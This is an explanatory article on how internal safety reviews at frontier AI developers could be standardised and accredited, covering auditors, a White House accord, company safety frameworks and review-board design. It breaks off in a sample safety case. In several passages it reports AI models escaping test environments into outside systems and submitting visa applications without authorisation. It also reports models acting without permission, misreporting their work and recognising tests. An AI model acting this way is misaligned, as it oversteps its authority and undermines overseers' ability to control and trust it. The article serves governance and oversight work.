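# Accreditation and standardisation of internal safety review at AI developers

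## What internal safety review is, and who can check it

In an internal safety review, an AI developer judges the risks of its own model and decides whether to train it further, use it inside the company, or release it. The stakes are highest with "frontier" systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Each developer runs the review with its own staff and under its own rules, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. Standardisation would give developers common requirements, so that an outsider could compare one company's approval with another's. Accreditation would add formal recognition, from a body outside the company, that the reviewers, or those who check them, are competent.

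### One model, from training to release

A large developer training a new model has usually published a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the company tracks, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it uses. Staff then measure the model against that policy.

Capability tests come first. Testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out how far it could help someone do things like break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Testers also look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. If the model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards, such as making it refuse certain requests from the general public. Staff then test the safeguards by trying to get the forbidden help anyway. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov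 of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests that ends with the release decision.

That decision goes to the review board, the body inside a developer that examines the safety evidence and approves, refuses or makes a recommendation. A board that only recommends leaves the decision with an executive, so boards with the same name may have very different powers. The evidence seldom makes the choice obvious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A board therefore has to judge how far to trust the results, and two careful boards could reach different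 decisions from the same results.

On release, the developer often publishes a system card, a report that mentions test results but may give few details of how testers reached them. Monitoring follows, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also want scrutiny to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can also do harm.

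Outsiders already take part in some internal safety review, largely on the developer's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI that it would get five business days to test the Astra model before release, but it got four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio and several other organisations follow, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more.

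### First, second and third parties

The terms for who checks whom come from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The international reference for these terms is ISO/IEC (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by two global standards bodies.

In first-party checking, an organisation checks its own work. Everything the developer's staff did in the account above is first-party. Internal audit is also first-party because it is part of the company, though it is separate from the teams it checks. It tests whether controls work and reports to the board of directors. In second-party checking, a prospective user checks the product. For example, a bank might try out a model before buying it. The developer does not control the bank, but the bank tests for its own purposes and does not have to tell anyone what it finds. A third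 party neither made the product nor has a user's interest in it.

People often confuse two kinds of third party that work on AI models. Evaluators test models or assess their risks, while auditors check claims, controls and decisions against criteria. If a model is good at hacking, an evaluator would try to determine how good. An auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests it committed to in its safety framework, who saw the results, and whether the company released the model regardless. Some organisations do both jobs.

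In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors of frontier developers need deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also argue against relying on the company, because firms in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

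An audit produces findings. In certification, an outside body states that an organisation, process or product meets a standard, and a customer or insurer can rely on that statement without reading the findings. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to do a particular task.

### The chain from developer to government

The developer reviews its model, an auditor checks the developer, an accreditor checks the auditor, and a government backs the accreditor with powers that private bodies lack.

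Each level of oversight guards against a conflict of interest in the level below it. A developer has a financial interest in releasing early. An auditor paid by the developer wants to be hired again, and the easiest way to achieve that is to be lenient. An accreditor can deter leniency by threatening to withdraw the auditor's accreditation. But an accreditor that depends on auditors' fees may become lenient too, and then only a public authority can compel rigorous checks.

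Brundage and colleagues propose institutions for the upper part of the chain, including an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US-listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

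In late 2026 little of this existed. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a federal review of frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The states have gone further. Illinois has legislated for safety audits and California has new laws for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of the field, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

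### Accrediting an auditor, accrediting a programme

The word "accreditation" has two easily confused uses. In conformity assessment, accreditors recognise the bodies that do the checking (the scope note of ISO/IEC's vocabulary refers to "the accreditation of conformity assessment bodies"). In AI, that means accrediting auditors. But accreditors of hospitals and universities recognise the institution that does the work. An accreditor could similarly recognise a developer's own review programme, meaning the board and its procedures, staff and records.

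Accrediting an auditing firm shows the public that the firm knows how to inspect a developer. The public learns nothing about any developer until the firm inspects one, and the firm may never be given access. Accrediting a developer's own review programme shows that the company has qualified people following an approved procedure. The company still makes the decision on each model itself, and it can make a bad decision even when the procedure is sound.

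A company could advertise an "accredited safety review" based on either arrangement, so it helps to ask who was accredited and for what task.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A review conducted only at release would have missed these incidents because they happened during testing. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would expand their work with outside evaluators, and Anthropic announced an arrangement for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company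 with access like an employee's. Incidents continued. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that in October a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action of a new federal task force. The task force told developers to report such incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

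### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, between the first disclosures and the visa episode, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note is now part of SpaceX. Under the Accord each company is to set up four layers of control:

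1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model follows human intentions) during training and deployment. They are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that sees to it that the company fixes what is wrong.
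3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether those same controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the process, receives the reports of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

Only the external auditor is outside the company. The internal team works for the developer, and the directors owe their duties to the company, however independent they are of management. The Accord covers only the developer and the auditor. It names no accreditor to check the auditor, and no federal agency supervises compliance.

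The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review points out that it creates no legal requirement and carries no penalties. According to the same analysis, the text does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how auditors should test, what they should report, or whether the public will see any of it. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the text does not set out how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, agree on a narrow scope, keep the report private, and still claim to have honoured the Accord. Amodei told reporters on the day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

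The signatories left open the possibility of legislation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring note that Congress is already considering a bill with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act, and that the Biden administration brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in 2023.

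The White House announced dates later, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December 2026. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This order is a little odd, because an auditor needs criteria to audit against and the companies may hire theirs a month before the minimum standards exist. The White House also called these "minimum internal standards", which leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

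### Consistency and independence

The value of any accreditation scheme depends on two questions, the first of which is whether accreditation can make reviews consistent. If two developers with similar models and similar test results come to opposite decisions, an outsider wants to know whether the models differ in some way that matters or one board is more lenient. Common requirements would help, and the Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring note that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Even with agreed standards, evidence would be needed to show whether boards that follow the same procedure reach the same decisions.

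A reviewer can be independent of a company's control without being impartial, because they may still have a stake in the result. The standards bodies ISO and IEC added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence" when they revised their vocabulary in 2020. Accenture, the consulting firm that supplies Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. However, it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them.

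Ties of this kind are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the work needs experts, whose careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave very few people able to do the job.

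## Writing requirements that every developer can be held to

The most detailed criteria so far for auditing AI developers are in the safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one.

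### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) differ in what triggers a review, how they define risk levels and how the company records its decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The calendar (a risk report every three to six months), plus any release that the company judges significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed | A model reaching "High" capability, before deployment, or "Critical" capability, during development as well | Early-warning tests, then a review before launch if the model has reached a "critical capability level" |
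| How the company defines risk levels | Four capability thresholds, each paired with the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make | Two levels: High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical could open new ones | A separate set of critical capability levels for each type of risk |
| Who decides, and on what record | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the risk report, and the public gets a redacted version | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations from reports on capabilities and safeguards, and company leaders decide | Safety councils inside the company review the response |

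Suppose a model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks and ordinary at everything else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track hacking as a severe risk, so under their frameworks the model could need extra safeguards before release. Anthropic's four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research, but not hacking. The model would therefore not cross any of them, though Anthropic could still hold it back.

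The companies also have different rules for models that are never released. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical capability level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Its staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

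Even one company could treat the same model differently over time, depending on what its rivals have released. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework could allow it to release a model of "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Anthropic can also argue that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the risk report.

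Anthropic's framework requires a fairly full risk report, which must give the evidence, the company's reasoning, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. The report must also consider whether decisions to deploy internally between reports still seem reasonable. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision. An auditor there would need to see both the recommendation and the decision to tell how often leaders overrule the group.

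### Process, outcomes and truthful claims

A common standard could specify how a company reviews a model or how safe the model has to be, or it could require the company's statements about its safety work to be true.

Requirements on process are the easiest to audit. An auditor can usually confirm from minutes and server logs, for example, whether the board met before a release. These requirements also suit companies with very different models. Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind about once a year, in which a third party assesses whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The company's policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The weakness of this approach is that a sound procedure can still end in a bad decision.

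Requirements on outcomes address what the public cares about and leave engineers free to choose their methods. They work when someone can measure the result. For example, one of Anthropic's public goals was to build an internal method of finding "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October. An outsider could repeat that comparison. It is much harder to measure whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a biological attack, the kind of outcome OpenAI's framework calls for, because such attacks are rare and a year without one is weak evidence that the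 safeguards work.

Requiring developers to be truthful avoids the argument about how safe is safe enough. The auditor checks whether the company's statements are true. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act partly takes this approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework and prohibits them from making materially false statements about whether they follow it. This approach can start immediately because the frameworks already exist.

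An accurate report can still mislead its readers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company said that leading indicators pointed to AI progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was correct, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number. A requirement on truthfulness should therefore cover misleading omissions, and the auditor needs the unredacted text to find them.

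The three approaches work best together. Process requirements can apply to every company now, and truthfulness requirements can hold each company to whatever else it has promised. Outcome requirements can follow as measurements improve. But a truthfulness requirement is only as demanding as the company's promise, which the company may change.

### When the developer can amend the standard

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting a higher grade of safeguards in place and assessing the model again.

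Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over competitors in building highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, in which case it will match their precautions. An auditor who found a model released without the required safeguards would have recorded a breach under the old policy, but the same release might comply with the new one if the company had explained itself in a risk report.

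Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make.

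These are serious reasons. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Its researchers value the new reports for their transparency, but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

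The standard is hard for outsiders to rely on because Anthropic can change it at will. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

An earlier episode shows how this can weaken a finding. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by clarifying the deadline and extending it to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. Still, an outside standard-setter would have weighed that explanation before granting the extension.

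The same problem affects the decision to bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic defines that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. In July it narrowed the definition so that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would no longer count, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. On 9 November it filed the system card for its newest model, in which it said that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner reports that the next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

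Companies also use this freedom to become stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company raised the standards a model must meet before training and delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But the same freedom lets a company loosen its rules again within months.

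One remedy is a minimum standard that the company cannot amend. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. A common standard could also require developers to give notice of any change and the reasons for it, and to apply the old version to any model already under review.

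A standard should also specify which document counts, because companies now have more than one. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In a list that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic's compliance framework for being weaker than its main policy and having no binding provisions on internal use.

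### The common texts on offer

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a shared rulebook. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it places one of the most capable models on the EU market, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must define its risk tiers in measurable terms. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that reasoning, and how it reached the decision, including whether outside evaluators contributed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance,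 such as a given amount of computing power used in training. It must log any changes to its framework and the reasons for them.

This would make different companies' records much easier to compare. Their decisions could still differ, because each company sets its own tiers and its own definition of acceptable risk. The main trigger is a launch on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may never meet that condition.

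The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published technical reports on how to set thresholds, test capabilities, choose safeguards and arrange third-party assessments. The reports are useful for drafting requirements because they describe what practitioners consider feasible. But no company has to follow them, and xAI does not belong to the group.

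The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could have more force. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers with industry funding and government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and later they would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

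OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that made the name public on 28 September, when the body was still only planned. The next day, the White House Accord committed several of the same companies to setting standards together, so the two efforts may merge or compete. Hassabis's outline deals mainly with testing models, and a body could do that well and still have no rules on how a company's own review board should work.

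A general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, leaves an assessor much to interpret. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation to produce open specifications that turn such standards into criteria an assessor can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company helped found Appia. Appia could supply the wording of a good requirement, but someone else would have to make developers adopt it.

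### Turning a promise into a requirement

Take the promise "major releases are reviewed for safety". An auditor could hardly ever find a company in breach of it, because the company decides what is major and what counts as a review. A testable version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

1. Trigger: The developer holds a review before it first gives anyone outside the company access to a model, before it first lets the model work unsupervised on internal systems, and whenever six months of further training have accumulated since the last review.
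2. Evidence: Staff give the board the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards, all run on the version under review. They include any outside evaluator's report and a list of planned tests that they did not run.
3. Quorum: At least five of the seven voting members take part, and at least two of those five have no role in building or selling the model.
4. Deadline: The board receives the evidence ten business days before it votes. Its approval lapses after 60 days, or sooner if the developer changes the model in a way that could affect the results.
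5. Record: Within two business days the board's secretary files the model's version number, the evidence, each member's vote, any dissent and any conditions. If an executive makes the final decision, the executive signs the record and gives reasons for departing from the board's advice.

An auditor can test this without being an expert on biological weapons. They take a list of models from the company's server logs, rather than from the review board, and look for a matching record for each one. A missing record or a vote on day six is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, which the company must correct. The auditor also compares version numbers, since a company might test one version and release another.

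Without the six-month clause, a developer could turn an approved model into a very different one through a series of small updates, and without the list of tests not run, staff could leave out a test they expected the model to fail. The requirement also needs an exception for emergencies, because a fix for a dangerous flaw may have to go out the same day. The chair could approve such a fix alone, provided the full board reviews it within a week.

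Even if the board misjudged the evidence, the record would show what its members knew when they voted, which an outsider needs in order to question their judgement.

### Would detailed standards freeze the science?

Many researchers object that the science is too young for detailed rules, and Anthropic's experience supports them. Its first policy specified how much computing power testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and how large a safety margin to leave between tests. By October 2024 it had dropped both numbers, saying that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. It had also found that testing every three months pushed staff to run frequent tests instead of improving them. If a regulator had written the computing and margin figures into law, companies might still be following them.

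However, most of what went out of date concerned how to test a model. The rules on who signs a decision and what goes into the file have aged better. A standard can therefore fix the trigger, quorum and record, and put test methods in an annex that experts revise often. The testing interval is harder to place because it belongs partly in each. OpenAI, in its blueprint for federal law, likewise asks for institutions that can update standards as evidence comes in.

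Some proposals rely less on fixed rules and more on a standing board. David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that issuing auditing standards could be actively harmful when the technology changes so quickly, and proposed a permanent board to develop and update audit methods. The legal scholar Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator controlled by the White House. Anthropic's policy relies more on case-by-case judgement, recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether each argument is good enough.

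A board of this kind could deal with a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and could accept a new test as soon as it appears. But a developer would not know in advance what the board would accept, and leniency would be hard to detect without fixed rules to check the board's decisions against. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

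A board can judge individual cases only if developers bring it their models and keep the evidence, so case-by-case judgement still needs fixed procedures. It would be reasonable to write the procedural requirements now and let a board decide whether the evidence in each case is good enough. If the board published its reasons, with confidential details removed, later boards could follow its decisions or explain why they disagreed, and common decisions could eventually become rules.

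## Setting up a review board that can stop a release

A developer could meet the sample requirement above and still release a model its review board had rejected, as long as an executive signed the record and gave reasons. A board can stop a release only if its refusal binds the chief executive and its members can refuse without risking their careers.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

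OpenAI's review board, the Safety Advisory Group, advises "leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership decides whether to release a model, and it can do so without hearing from the group, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear.

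Only a company's directors can overrule its leadership. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*.

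The committee's part in writing the rules is less clear. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised that the committee would approve the framework that defines success for a model launch. But under the April 2025 framework, proposed changes go to the advisory group for a recommendation and then to leadership. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing another version, so these arrangements may change again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It says these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but not who reviews them otherwise.

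At Anthropic, the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the risk report. The officer is an employee who makes sure the company carries out its policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post in 2024. The Long-Term Benefit Trust influences a release mostly indirectly, by appointing directors to the board, which can replace the chief executive. The exception is when a risk report relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

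Google DeepMind uses internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework named three that might approve the company's plan for a model that had reached a critical capability level: an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. The framework does not specify who appoints the members, how they vote or who can overrule them. Google's management and the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, presumably have final authority.

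None of the three companies' frameworks reserves a seat for an outsider on the body that first reviews a model, or arranges for anyone except the company to pay the reviewers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted this structure in October 2025, after negotiating conditions. A year later *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, pointed out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who does not sit on the company's board.

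The site calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must put the nonprofit's mission first while seeking a higher valuation for the company. The makeup of the Foundation's board supports this concern. A majority is six votes, so even if Kolter and Christiano both wanted to reverse a release, they would need at least four directors who also sit on the company's board.

The agreement with California partly addresses this. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. It also lets the safety committee halt a release that the rules would otherwise allow, and keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards may also hear about a risky project sooner.

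These terms give the committee real formal power, so the dispute is mostly about whether its members would use it. Outsiders can't easily judge this without a case in which the committee overruled management. *OpenAI Report Card* also relays doubts about whether the Foundation has given the committee enough staff, as the agreement requires. A few part-time directors without their own experts would depend on management's account of the model they were supposed to check. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested that claim yet.

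### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Most public information about the evidence comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. Jain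 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users.

OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. If it followed its own framework, the chief executive or a designee decided, perhaps after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Nothing public shows whether the group met, what it recommended, or whether the directors' committee took part.

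It is also unclear which rule the model failed. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but not a tendency to exceed instructions. The test results could still have reached the group by another route. OpenAI may argue that a model with a high level of a tracked capability is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and the framework lists lying to the user as evidence against that claim. Or the safety team may have applied a separate, unpublished standard for product releases.

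The lack of a published standard matters more with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it, such as the fault being much milder or the stronger safeguards it says it added. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI lowered it. The system card also reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, so its good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

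Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for giving up a product launch but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The episode is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI when its leaders take them seriously, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the reviewers wanted to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to ship.

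### Remit, members and appointment

American universities and hospitals have decades of experience with boards that can block research. Under the federal regulations known as the Common Rule, most federally funded research on human beings needs approval from an institutional review board before it begins. The board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist, and at least one person who has no other tie to the institution and no close relative with such a tie. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

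An AI developer would first have to define which decisions need the board's approval. These should include using a model internally and restarting a paused training run. The board's remit should cover bad behaviour as well as dangerous capabilities, or a case like GPT-6.1 might never reach it. OpenAI's rule that the advisory group settles unclear cases is worth copying, because a product team could otherwise avoid review by describing a new model as a small update.

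The members need enough expertise to question the evidence. A board reviewing a model that is good at hacking and biology needs specialists in both, and someone who understands how tests of AI systems go wrong. A member without a technical background is useful too, because the staff presenting the evidence then have to explain in lay terms why the model is safe.

The conflict-of-interest rule is harder to transfer. A university can exclude the researcher running a study and still have hundreds of disinterested colleagues. Staff at AI developers often own shares in the company, so a strict rule would exclude nearly all of them. A developer could instead exclude anyone who worked on the model or whose bonus depends on its launch, pay reviewers in cash, and fill some seats from outside. Whoever makes the final decision needs the same scrutiny for conflicts. At OpenAI, Altman or his designee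 makes the final decision on releases, and *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

One outsider among five members can ask awkward questions but can't outvote the other four, and the Common Rule lets the institution choose that person. It would be safer for an AI developer to have at least two outsiders on the board and to require at least one of them to be present for any vote.

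How members are appointed matters as much as who they are. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, so leadership can drop someone who annoys it by letting the term run out. A committee of independent directors could instead appoint members for a single term of perhaps three years, and remove them early only for misconduct or neglect, with written reasons. This would also make a poor reviewer harder to replace.

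### The safety case: the file a board reviews

A board may struggle to see what a large set of test results proves. A safety case organises the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced them.

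The author starts with the claim the board has to accept, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A much simplified case for a model that knows a great deal about biology might look like this:

1. Main claim: Releasing this model to the public will not give an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
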